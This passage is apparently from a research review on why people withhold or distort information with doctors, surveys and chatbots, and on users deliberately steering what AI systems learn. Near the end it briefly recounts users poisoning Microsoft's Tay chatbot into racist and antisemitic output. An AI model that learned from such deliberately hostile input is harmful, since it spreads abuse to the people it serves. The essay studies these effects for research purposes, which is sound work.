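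More privacy does not always bring more disclosure. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (2014), Murdoch, Simon and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 324 male veterans of the 1991 Gulf War and randomly assigned each man one of three levels of privacy. Among those who replied, 14.8% reported sexual abuse when the questionnaire had an identifying code, 33.3% when only the return envelope had one, and 13.6% when the reply was fully anonymous. Each figure comes from fewer than 70 men. The researchers suspect that each level of privacy led different people to reply, which would change the results even if nobody became more honest.

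The same veterans were more likely to screen positive for post-traumatic stress when they could be identified (85.2%) than when they could not (75.8%), though the difference may be due to chance. All of them had applied for disability benefits for that condition, and some may have thought that reporting symptoms would support their claim. Being identified can lead people to report more or fewer symptoms, depending on whether they expect reporting them to help or harm them.

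### Checking answers against medical records

In *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, Nevin (2009) used the US military's medical database, rather than anonymous answers, to check a form that service members fill in before deployment. One question was whether they had sought counselling or care for their mental health in the past year. Among 11,179 people who filled in the form and went to Afghanistan, 465 had a mental health diagnosis on record from the year before they left. Only 224 of the 465 (48.2%) answered yes.

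The published odds ratio of 41.8 implies that about 230 people without a diagnosis also answered yes. The odds of a yes were 224 ÷ 241 = 0.93 among people with a diagnosis, so they were 0.93 ÷ 41.8 = 0.022 among the 10,714 people without one.

| | Answered yes | Did not answer yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on record | 224 | 241 | 465 |
| No diagnosis on record | about 230 | about 10,480 | 10,714 |
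| Total | about 455 | about 10,720 | 11,179 |

About 455 people answered yes, and 465 had a diagnosis. Anyone who compared only those totals, 4.1% and 4.2% of the group, would have concluded that the question worked well. In fact, more than half of the people with a diagnosis had not reported it, and other people's answers filled the gap. The formula for an observed rate gives the same result:

0.042 × 0.482 + 0.958 × 0.0215 = 0.041

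A plausible total can therefore hide a low disclosure rate. The number of users a chatbot company flags as suicidal could roughly match the estimate from national surveys even if the company misses half of the suicidal users and wrongly flags a similar number of other people.

Many of the 230 were probably telling the truth. They may have talked to a chaplain or a social worker, or had counselling that did not lead to a diagnosis. Nevin calculates that if all of them had sought care, the disclosure rate among those who sought it would be 65.6%. The true rate may be even lower, because this figure leaves out anyone without a diagnosis who sought care and denied it.

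The 48.2% could also understate service members' candor. About one in six people with a diagnosis had an attention-deficit disorder, which they may not have considered a mental health problem. If all of them answered no for that reason, excluding them would raise the rate to about 58%. The study also covered only people who deployed, so it missed anyone who reported treatment and was kept home because of it. There may not have been many, since 210 people deployed even though a clinician had marked their latest form "not deployable".

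Records also can't show why someone answered no. Murdoch and colleagues found that official records listed 84.2% of the veterans who replied to them as receiving disability benefits, but only 68.4% said they were. The gap was largest among veterans who replied fully anonymously, of whom 80.3% were receiving benefits and 59.1% said so. Fear of exposure is unlikely to explain that, and some of the missing answers in Nevin's study may likewise come from misunderstanding or haste.

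These omissions can be dangerous. *Mental Health Standards for Combat Deployment*, a letter to a psychiatric journal, cites a related study of mefloquine, a malaria drug that people with mental disorders should not take. Nearly one in seven service members with a documented psychiatric or neurological reason to avoid the drug received it anyway. According to the letter, the form had only one question about mental health. In a later study with a 15-item questionnaire, referrals rose from about 0.2% of personnel to 7.7%, so the old form may have missed at least some problems because of poor questioning rather than concealment.

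### What people expect an honest answer to lead to

Soldiers' fears about confidentiality are partly justified. A clinician must tell a commander about a serious risk of harm to the patient, other people or a mission, and the Military Health System's *What Providers Need to Know about Confidentiality and Mental Health* adds further cases, such as inpatient care. But many service members think the rules require more disclosure than they do. *Perceptions of Mental Health Confidentiality Policies and Practices in the U.S. Military* (Wong, Waymouth and colleagues, 2025) found that 30.9% of personnel surveyed in 2022 thought any diagnosis had to be reported to a commander, and 23.3% thought any mental health care had to be reported.

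Nearly 90% of respondents said they would limit what they told military mental health providers because of privacy concerns. Only 2.8% of those invited took part, and they probably had an unusual interest in the subject, so this is not an estimate for the whole armed forces. Within the sample, worry about confidentiality was more common among people with mental health needs, and most common among those with untreated needs. If that holds more widely, the people screening is supposed to find are the least likely to disclose their problems.

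A civilian study comes closer to a monitored chat in one respect, because high scores triggered a response. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent people with recent suicidal thoughts three short surveys a day on their phones for 30 days. If someone rated their wish to die or suicidal thoughts at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours. Afterwards, 81 participants recalled having had suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 48 (59%) said they had denied or understated the thoughts at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. Like the figures for patients who have "ever" withheld something, these count people, whereas correcting chat statistics would require a rate per answer.

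Most of those who had considered hiding or understating their thoughts did not want the researchers to contact them. About half feared emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared being sent to hospital against their will. The researchers had explained the procedure in detail beforehand, and none of the 78 check-ins they completed led to either outcome. When they later asked what would have made honest answers easier, 23 of the 43 people who made a suggestion said they would be fully comfortable only without certain safety measures, such as the phone call. Three said knowing someone would check on them had made it easier to be honest.

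## Whether people tell machines more than they tell other people

The medical and military figures may not carry over to AI, because a chatbot cannot think less of anyone. Patients in Levy's surveys most often kept quiet to avoid judgement or embarrassment. If those reasons disappear when people type to a machine, users hide less from chatbots than patients hide from doctors. Since the 1960s, researchers have compared what people tell computers with what they tell other people. They have mostly found that people are more candid with computers, but how much more depends heavily on the question and on who might see the answer.

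### Computers and human interviewers

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. Each compared how much personal or unflattering information people gave on a computer with how much they gave in an interview or on paper. People disclosed 0.62 standard deviations more on computers than in face-to-face interviews, so the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 73% of those interviewed did. The gain over paper forms was only 0.20 standard deviations, which puts the average person at a computer above about 58% of those using paper. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer.

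The gain in disclosure was larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. It was also smaller in later studies, falling from 0.63 in those published up to 1982 to 0.28 in 1983–86, rising to 0.44 in 1987–91, and falling again in 1992–94. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that the gain shrank because people had learned what computers could do with their answers. They found little direct support for this, since students, who probably knew computers better than other adults did, were no less candid with them.

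Some of the largest increases in disclosure concern illegal or stigmatised behaviour. In the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males, Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to answer either on paper or on a computer that played the questions aloud. Estimates of sex between males, injection drug use and sex with people who inject drugs were at least three times as high in the computer group. Both groups entered their own answers, so the experiment did not compare a machine with a human listener. The young men may have worried that someone nearby would read a paper form.

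Later reviews comparing surveys on computers and on paper disagree, apparently because they cover different kinds of questions. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 results from 125,672 people and found that people reported more undesirable behaviour on computers, especially when the subject was highly sensitive and they answered alone. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* covers scales of personality, psychological symptoms and the wish to look good, and reports a difference of 0.01, which is practically zero. Privacy may matter less on a personality scale because rating one's own character is less risky than admitting to a crime.

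People still leave a lot unreported when there is no interviewer. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a review of seven studies in which people reported illegal drug use a median of 1.3 times as often when they recorded their own answers as when they gave them to an interviewer. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that face-to-face interviews captured only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States. If the same factor of 1.3 applied to abortion, removing the interviewer would raise the share reported to about 46%, leaving more than half unreported.

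Higher reported rates are not always more accurate. *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* describes 398 people in Kenya, recruited for an HIV trial, who answered the same questions on a computer and face to face. On the computer, 10.8% of the men reported injecting drugs, compared with 2.3% in the interview. For women who reported having paid for sex, the figures were 49.3% and 5.8%. Many of the women sold sex, and some may have thought the question asked whether they had been paid.

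When they answered on the computer, the same volunteers were less likely to report the behaviours that researchers were recruiting for, such as sex work. Some may have exaggerated these behaviours to staff so they could join the trial, much as veterans seeking disability benefits may have had a reason to report symptoms. If so, a machine could reduce false reports as well as concealment. *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics* found that people in rural South Africa who entered their own answers reported more socially undesirable sexual behaviour but also left more questions blank.

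Computers do little to encourage disclosure when other people can see the screen. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* found that, among 368 adolescents in Minnesota, those who answered on paper reported more drug use, sexual activity and other sensitive matters than those who used computers. The computer users who sat very close to other students reported the least.

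### An interviewer with nobody behind it

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, including the presence of another person and the wording on the page. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) isolated the effect of believing that somebody is listening. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk about their mental health with an animated interviewer. The interviewer nodded, made sympathetic remarks and asked about topics such as sleep.

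The researchers told some participants that software ran the interviewer, and told others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Within each group, a person actually controlled the interviewer in some sessions and software did in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of what participants believed from the effect of who or what was in control.

People who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of being judged, averaging 16.5, compared with 18.6 for those who believed a person was in control. They were also less likely to describe themselves in implausibly flattering terms. Whether a person was actually in control did not significantly affect either measure. One participant who had heard about the observers complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

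The effect is moderate and somewhat uncertain. The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its own averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers analysed only 154 people, after excluding some sessions that went wrong and everyone who did not believe what they had been told. People who believed it may differ from those who doubted it. The researchers also measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. According to USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, a journal paper from the same group did measure disclosure and found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

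For chatbots, a more important limit is that the researchers promised both groups anonymity. Participants had no reason to expect their interviews to reach an employer or a court, and the researchers did not measure trust or concern about privacy. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people stop worrying about a live listener and have little else to worry about.

In a later study from the same laboratory, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) asked 24 members of the US National Guard, recently back from Afghanistan, about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form that went into their military records, 0.33 on an anonymised version and 0.79 to a virtual interviewer. However, the interviewer used gentler, more open wording than the forms and always came after the anonymised form.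 Either difference could have led the soldiers to report more symptoms.

In a second study, Lucas and colleagues used identical wording with 126 serving personnel and veterans, who reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the virtual interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymised form. This difference could be due to chance, and it came entirely from people with milder symptoms. Serving personnel reported far fewer symptoms than veterans (0.16 against 1.27), and the virtual interviewer did not significantly narrow that gap. The serving personnel may have been healthier, but they also had military careers to protect.

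### What people say they tell chatbots

People now ask chatbots about subjects they find awkward. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for Pew, a public-opinion research centre. Of these adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. One purpose was getting information on matters they were uncomfortable talking about, which 18% of all adults had done, or about 53% of those who used chatbots for health.

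Yet only 29% of these health users said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Another 42% would be somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Since 53% take awkward subjects to a chatbot, at least 24% must do so without being very comfortable sharing their own information. Someone can ask how doctors treat gonorrhoea without saying that they have it, so a developer who counted such questions would learn what people are curious about but not how many of them are ill.

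Seeking emotional support requires more personal detail than asking about treatment, and Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that one in ten adults used chatbots for it. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, conducted in June 2026, gives a rough idea of how common such disclosures are. Among AI users, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone such as a close friend, parent, doctor or therapist, as did 56% of self-described AI enthusiasts.

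Respondents to the same survey had little trust in the companies that receive these secrets. Only 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 39% did not trust them at all. DuckDuckGo benefits from both findings because it sells privacy tools and runs its own private chat service. It also describes the question about secrets inconsistently, in one place as covering things people had kept from a trusted person and in another as covering things they had "never shared with another person", which is a much stronger claim. The finding of low trust is more believable because it fits Pew's polling, in which 71% of respondents expected AI to make personal data less secure, according to The Next Web (2026).

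Some of this candour may come from not knowing how chats can be used. In DuckDuckGo's sample, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that a court or the police could obtain chats by subpoena. If people are confiding partly because they don't know this, disclosure rates could fall as they learn more, even if companies change nothing.

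Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 US chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice*. Respondents were generally uncomfortable sharing personal data and doubted that chatbots handled it responsibly. They were most guarded about credit card, social security and phone numbers, and more willing to share their preferences or facts about their relationships. A developer has little use for a credit card number, so this kind of reluctance need not bias what the developer learns. The researchers recruited partly among friends and colleagues, so their sample may not resemble chatbot users in general.

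Worry about privacy can also change with the news. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, used software to sort about 2.5 million Reddit posts from a forum about ChatGPT. Only 1.2% concerned security or privacy, and of those, 43.7% were about what data the services collect. Worry about sharing with third parties increased after Microsoft invested in OpenAI. The study covered Reddit posts rather than conversations with chatbots, but if people tell chatbots less when they are more worried, such news could also distort comparisons of chats from different periods.

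### Students who saw a privacy warning

People's behavior with a chatbot can differ from what they say in a survey. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, researchers watched ten computer science students use a simulated version of ChatGPT for tasks such as searching a housing contract and drafting emails. The materials contained invented names, addresses, social security numbers and other private details. The researchers did not tell the students beforehand that they were studying privacy.

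In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. One left out a few at first but later stopped doing so, and one hardly used the chatbot. Nobody opened the settings that would have kept their conversations out of training, although these were available, as they are in ChatGPT.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of private information. It highlighted the details and offered to delete them, replace them with false ones or make some of them vaguer. Eight students now disguised at least some of the details, and three of them disguised everything the panel flagged. But only one student looked for sensitive information that the panel could not detect. Four others noticed such information, or suspected it was there, but did nothing about it.

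Most students decided what to withhold based on whether they thought the chatbot needed it. They kept names when a summary would make no sense without them and removed birth dates that had nothing to do with the question. Some also considered how sensitive a detail was, whose it was and how much effort it would take to hide. One student stopped disguising details after opting out of training, reasoning that the chatbot's owners would "lose a lot of money if they actually train on it". Another opted out but was not confident that it would work.

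The panel did not change who would receive the information, so it must have worked by drawing attention to the risk or by making protection easier. One student said they would not normally disguise details but that clicking a button was easy. The study had ten students, used invented data and always introduced the panel in the second session, so it doesn't show how many ordinary users would react the same way. But it suggests that when users don't withhold details in chat logs, this is poor evidence of trust.

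The students' rule of sharing what the task needs would have different effects in a medical conversation. Someone who wants help with a contract can remove every private detail and still get a good answer, but someone who wants to know whether a medicine is safe with cocaine has to mention the cocaine or get a worse answer. Mentioning it creates a riskier record. If they leave it out, the developer also loses a fact that matters.

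### Fear of the listener and fear of the record

People can be candid with a machine and still distrust the company behind it, because they care separately about who is listening now and who may read their words later. No person is listening when someone talks to a chatbot, but the conversation leaves a record. People were less afraid with the animated interviewer because they thought nobody was judging them at that moment. Pew's respondents, by contrast, were considering whether to put their health information into a commercial service.

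Experiments that vary only one of these things support this explanation. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read the answer later. *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires* (1999) reports that people gave less flattering accounts of themselves when they were anonymous, and also when they answered online rather than on paper.

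The possible consequences of an answer can affect people's candor more than whether they give it to a machine. Wilkerson, Nagao and Martin, in *Socially desirable responding in computerized questionnaires*, had 85 students answer questions as if for a job or as if for a consumer survey, either on paper or on a computer. How much the students tried to look good depended more on the questionnaire's purpose than on whether they used a computer. Warner's soldiers are a stronger example, since they reported far fewer problems on the named form even though only that form was on a computer. Many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants hid suicidal thoughts when answering a survey on their phones, because an honest answer could prompt a call.

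If the same reasoning holds, patients who fear the record will probably say less when AI note-taking software records their visit and drafts the doctor's notes. They still have to face the doctor, and the software adds a fuller record than the doctor would have written. Patients who mainly fear the doctor's reaction could say more if the software frees the doctor to listen and build rapport, which tends to make people more open.

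### People who never use a chatbot

Studies of chatbot users leave out anyone whose distrust has kept them away. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 51% said they never used chatbots. The share was 34% among people under 30 and 77% among people aged 65 or over. It was 29% among Asian Americans, compared with 50% to 54% among white, Black and Hispanic Americans.

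| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concern about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 14% |

For about 28% of all US adults (54% of 51%), concern about personal information is a major reason they give chatbots no data. In the earlier medical survey that Patel and colleagues cite, only 4% had avoided care or a prescription because of privacy worries. The questions differ, and sick people can't skip a doctor as easily as a chatbot. Even so, people staying away is probably a much bigger source of missing data for AI developers than for doctors.

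The 28% may overstate how many people stay away from chatbots because of distrust. Gottfried and colleagues gave people a list of reasons, and someone with no use for a chatbot can readily agree that privacy is also a concern. Inflection AI's *Taking no seriously* describes a survey of 101 non-users who first explained themselves in their own words. Most said they had no need for a chatbot, but when shown 25 possible reasons, they endorsed many of them. As an AI company, Inflection AI may prefer to think that people stay away for lack of interest, but a list could plausibly prompt people to endorse more reasons. The same applies to Levy's survey of patients.

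These absences make users look more trusting than the public. In Pew's June survey, 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Among people who used chatbots for health, 26% were uncomfortable sharing health information, but that figure leaves out many of the most worried people, who had already stayed away. If privacy guarantees brought some of them in, the average user might become less candid even as the company learned about more of the population.

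### Which reasons for silence carry over

Fear of judgement and embarrassment should weaken most when people talk to a machine, so the 61% to 81% of patients who had ever withheld an everyday fact probably overstates how many would withhold one from a chatbot. These fears won't disappear, because some subjects are still painful to write about and a chatbot can still lecture a user about drinking. Gratch and colleagues also cite a study in which patients presented themselves more favourably over time to a virtual human but less favourably to a text-based system. A chatbot with a face or a human-like voice might therefore bring back some of the fear that plain text removes.

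Patients also withheld facts to avoid a difficult next step. Most users have less reason to do this with a chatbot, because it can't order a test or admit them to hospital, but the difference shrinks if they think a conversation about suicide could lead to a police visit. People who leave out facts because they seem irrelevant should do so about as often with a chatbot, unless it asks better questions than a doctor does.

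People's concern about what is kept on record should persist with chatbots and may grow, because a chat service can keep their exact words, while a doctor usually writes a summary. Among patients, 12% to 27.5% withheld information over privacy concerns, and there is no good reason to assume a lower rate with chatbots. Fear of legal consequences should persist for the same reason.

Greater candour about embarrassing facts could even make some comparisons less accurate. Suppose 10% of people have an embarrassing but harmless condition and 10% use an illegal drug. If 50% of those with the condition and 40% of the drug users told a doctor, the doctor would see rates of 5% and 4%, both too low but nearly equal. If a chatbot raised disclosure of the condition to 80% but left disclosure of drug use at 40%, its developer would see rates of 8% and 4%, and might conclude that the condition was twice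 as common as the drug use.

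## Experiments in which people knew their choices would train an algorithm

Patients and soldiers who hid facts were mostly protecting themselves from judgement or possible consequences. People can also change their answers to influence what a system learns. Researchers have looked for this behaviour using a bargaining game and a music player, telling some participants that an algorithm would learn from their choices.

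### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both receive the proposed amounts, and otherwise neither receives anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Each rejection costs them money, so the game measures how much people will give up to refuse an unfair split.

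Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the game in five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI. Those told that their choices would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than those who were not told this, even when they could not benefit from the trained AI.

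The researchers later told participants that their choices would no longer train anything, then had them play again. Those who had trained an AI kept behaving as they had before, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they had formed a habit. So if a developer turned off training to collect unaffected answers from the same users, the answers might still be altered.

An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), gives an idea of the size of the effect. In each of its two experiments, participants received 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Offers of $1 to $3 counted as unfair. The table shows how many more unfair offers the training groups rejected than the control groups did, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

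| Experiment | People training an AI | Who would meet the trained AI | Extra rejection of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | The participant | 0.36 |
| Second | 127 | The participant | 0.62 |
| Second | 107 | Only other people | 0.69 |

The average person training an AI rejected more unfair offers than about 64% of the control group did in the first experiment, and more than about three-quarters did in the second.

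Self-interest could explain the first result only for participants who expected to meet the AI in a later session. Those whose AI would meet only others had nothing to gain later, yet they rejected unfair offers just as often. Participants received a bonus of 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, and 15% in the later session. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. If the AI then learned to offer $5 instead of $2, a participant who met it would gain 45 cents.

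Both training groups in the second experiment also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, apparently because they turned down more offers of $4. They seem to have taught the AI a stricter standard than people apply when they play for themselves. A developer who treated their choices as ordinary preferences would overestimate the share people insist on.

The sums at stake were tiny, and Treiman and colleagues cite evidence that people accept more unfair offers when there is more money to lose. But users also lose almost nothing by giving a chatbot a false rating, so small stakes may be a fair model of that case.

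### Whether the players meant to teach the AI

Rejecting an unfair offer counts as steering only if the person does it to change what the AI learns. The researchers in the 2024 study did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of them, told Washington University in St. Louis that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

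The 2023 experiments allow for another explanation. The training groups, unlike the control groups, saw a picture of a webcam in every round to remind them that an AI was learning from them. Some people may have felt watched and behaved as they thought they should, without caring what the AI would learn.

In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that their choices would train an AI to respond to proposals, which either they or other people would make in a later session. Participants who expected to make the later proposals themselves could have earned more by accepting low offers, because they would have collected the money and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Instead, participants rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on calculation.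 But people who deliberately wanted to create a fair AI would make the same choices, so the result is mainly evidence against self-interest as the motive.

Knowing about the training may not by itself change what people do. In the first of two experiments in *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to take part in AI training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in without reading the information. They behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. This makes it less likely that a vague sense of taking part in AI training explains the earlier results.

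Participants chose whether to read the explanation, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. The second experiment compared brief and detailed explanations, which produced similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour. That suggests the amount of detail matters little, but it doesn't show whether reading the explanation changed people or whether the difference came mainly from who chose to read it.

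Informed and uninformed users supply different data, so a change in the share of informed users can look like a change in opinion. Suppose that people who know how their data will be used reject 60% of unfair offers and everyone else rejects 40%. If 10% of users are informed, the developer sees a rejection rate of 42%. If news coverage raises the informed share to 50%, the rejection rate rises to 50%, although nobody has become less tolerant of unfair offers. About half of the AI users in DuckDuckGo's survey were unaware or unsure of how chatbots use their conversations for training, so the informed share could still rise considerably.

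### Using a music player to get better songs

Treiman's participants knew that an AI would learn from them but not how. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, varied what people believed about the learning. They had 750 people use a music player they had built. They told half that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn people's musical preferences.

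Participants first listened to music as they would on a service such as Spotify. In a second session, each participant saw one of three descriptions, chosen at random, of how the algorithm learned. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so differences between the groups could not come from the algorithm adapting to each person. On a real platform, a user who clicks "like" more often soon gets different songs, which makes it hard to tell whether later clicks reflect a change in the user or in the songs.

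People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time. The descriptions also affected how much people's listening times varied from song to song. Someone who compared only the clicks might have thought that the first group had much stronger opinions about the music. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake if it announced that thumbs-up ratings now counted for more, and then took the extra ratings as a sign that people liked the new model.

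Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Telling people that an algorithm pays attention to likes can sound like a request to click "like". Cen and colleagues reject this as the main explanation, partly because participants who expected recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure from those who didn't, even though both groups had the same researchers to please. We would expect this difference if people were trying to improve their own recommendations.

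The argument is good but not conclusive, because people who expect something in return may just pay more attention to a task. A wish to please could also explain part of the 1.9-fold difference, even if the promise of recommendations had its own effect.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour to the algorithms on the platforms they normally used. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Others switched to their browser's private mode, kept separate accounts for different moods or hid their preferences so that the algorithm would not pigeonhole them. A sizeable share said they did not want to manipulate their algorithm.

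These answers suggest that steering is common, but little of it seems to come from distrust. Someone who clicks "like" more often to get better songs is cooperating with the system. People who hide a guilty pleasure expect the system to use the information badly, but the worst likely result is worse song recommendations. The survey also asked about platforms that tailor content to each user. People who rate a chatbot's answer may see no benefit themselves, so they may have less reason to steer unless they care about the answers other users get.

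### How steering misleads a platform

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, use game theory to work out how such behaviour affects a platform. Their model has four steps, and the last two repeat:

1. The platform commits to a set of possible models of the user and to an algorithm. The algorithm decides what to show, depending on how likely the platform thinks each model is.
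2. The user, who knows what the platform has committed to, chooses how to respond to anything it might show.
3. The platform shows something, such as a video, and the user responds, for instance by clicking on it or scrolling past. Each receives a payoff between 0 and 1.
4. The platform updates its beliefs about the user with Bayes' rule.

For each user model, the rule is:

new probability = old probability × chance of this response under the model ÷ sum of the same product over all models

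A naive user chooses the response with the highest payoff in the current round. A strategic user chooses responses that give the highest average payoff in the long run, given how the platform learns from them. Because the timing of the payoff doesn't matter to a strategic user, a platform can't remove the incentive to act strategically by waiting before it uses new data.

Suppose a video platform assumes that each user is either an enthusiast, who clicks on 90% of cooking videos, or a casual viewer, who clicks on 30%. It starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50%. After one click, the probability that the user is an enthusiast rises to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%, and after a second click to 90%. The platform shows enthusiasts only cooking videos and casual viewers a mixture.

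A user might enjoy 90% of cooking videos but hate a feed with nothing else. If they are naive, they click on 90% of the cooking videos, get only cooking videos, and eventually get bored and leave. If they are strategic, they click on only 30%, so the platform classifies them as a casual viewer and shows them the mixture they want. They stay, which is also better for the platform. Neither of the platform's models describes someone who loves cooking videos but wants variety, and the strategic clicks make up for that. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic users can help a platform in this way if its algorithm stays fixed and its interests are close enough to the user's.

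The platform can go wrong when it uses the same data for another purpose. Suppose it considers adding a cooking channel that people can open whenever they like. Based on its records, it would expect this user to click on 30% of the videos there. But clicks on the new channel would not affect the main feed, so the user would have no reason to hold back and would click on 90%. The platform would therefore underestimate their interest by two-thirds. Collecting more clicks under the old algorithm would make it more confident in the wrong estimate.

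According to Cen and colleagues, some Uber drivers who learn that the company's algorithm doesn't punish frequent cancellations may cancel badly paid rides they would otherwise have taken. If Uber used those cancellations to predict how many rides drivers would accept under a stricter rule, its estimate would probably be too low.

Adding more user models normally makes a platform's predictions more accurate. Cen and colleagues show that it can also lower the platform's payoff, because strategic users change their behaviour in response to the models as well as to the algorithm.

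A platform also can't avoid this problem for long by measuring something that users don't think about. If people use the "like" button strategically, a company can instead track how long they look at each post, but they may change how they scroll once they find out. In the music player experiment, people did change how long they listened when they thought the algorithm used listening time. A chatbot company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with a measure of whether people continue the conversation could expect the same if users learned about it.

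The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform works. Cen and colleagues expect imperfect knowledge to make the effects worse. Imperfect knowledge would at least make them harder to predict, because users who are wrong about an algorithm may distort their behaviour in ways that don't serve their own purposes. But people who never think about the algorithm behave naively, and most of Treiman's participants in 2026 chose not to read about the algorithm.

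### Whether a trustworthy platform gets honest data

Cen and colleagues recommend removing the reasons for strategic behaviour instead of trying to outwit users. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to act strategically and guarantees them an average payoff of at least κ. They argue that people would then behave as if unaware of the algorithm, and that the platform could safely use the data for other purposes.

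Within the model, this follows almost directly from the definition, because users who can't do better than to respond naively have no reason to respond differently. That argument doesn't depend on the guaranteed payoff, but requiring one excludes platforms that get undistorted data by being useless. For example, if a service showed everyone random videos, users would have no reason to act strategically, because nothing they did would change what they saw. Payoffs in the model never fall below 0, so the service would qualify as trustworthy at κ = 0, but not at any κ above what random videos are worth to the user.

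The cooking platform could come closer to meeting the definition by adding a button that lets users request more variety. The user could then click on every video they liked without being shown only similar videos. Cen and colleagues suggest feedback mechanisms and a choice of algorithms for this purpose, and both could also show the platform what its users don't trust.

Outside the model, data can be false even when people don't act strategically. A patient who is too embarrassed to tell any doctor about their drinking gives the same answer whatever the doctor does with it. In the model's terms, this patient is naive, because they choose the response that is less painful at the time. An algorithm that gave them no reason to act strategically would still learn from a false answer.

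The model also leaves out courts, employers and everyone else who might see the data, because payoffs depend only on what the platform shows and how the user responds. Even if a chatbot gave excellent answers and didn't reward false ratings, its users might still not mention an abortion. Including the risk of prosecution in the user's payoff would make the model more realistic, but then the platform could not guarantee that payoff by itself, because it doesn't control the courts. Rare disasters also barely change an average. A user with a payoff of 0.8 in 999 conversations and 0 in one that reaches the police still averages about 0.799.

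Users in the model know how the platform behaves, but real users have to guess, and what they disclose depends on what they believe. Meeting both conditions would therefore improve the data only if users believed the platform had met them. A platform might also break its promises and still receive candid data from people who hadn't found out.

People in Treiman's experiments gave up money to train an AI that they would never meet. If users care how a platform treats others, being treated well themselves gives them no reason to stop steering its AI. Users also disagree about what is fair. Treiman and colleagues give the example of kidney allocation, where people dispute how much a patient's age, time on the waiting list and urgency should count. Someone who wanted an AI to favour younger patients and someone who wanted it to favour those who had waited longest could both have a reason to exaggerate,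 whatever the AI did.

Some people steer an algorithm's training for worse reasons. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it was supposed to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Guaranteeing those users that they would be treated well would not have given them a reason to stop.

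### Photographers who stopped uploading

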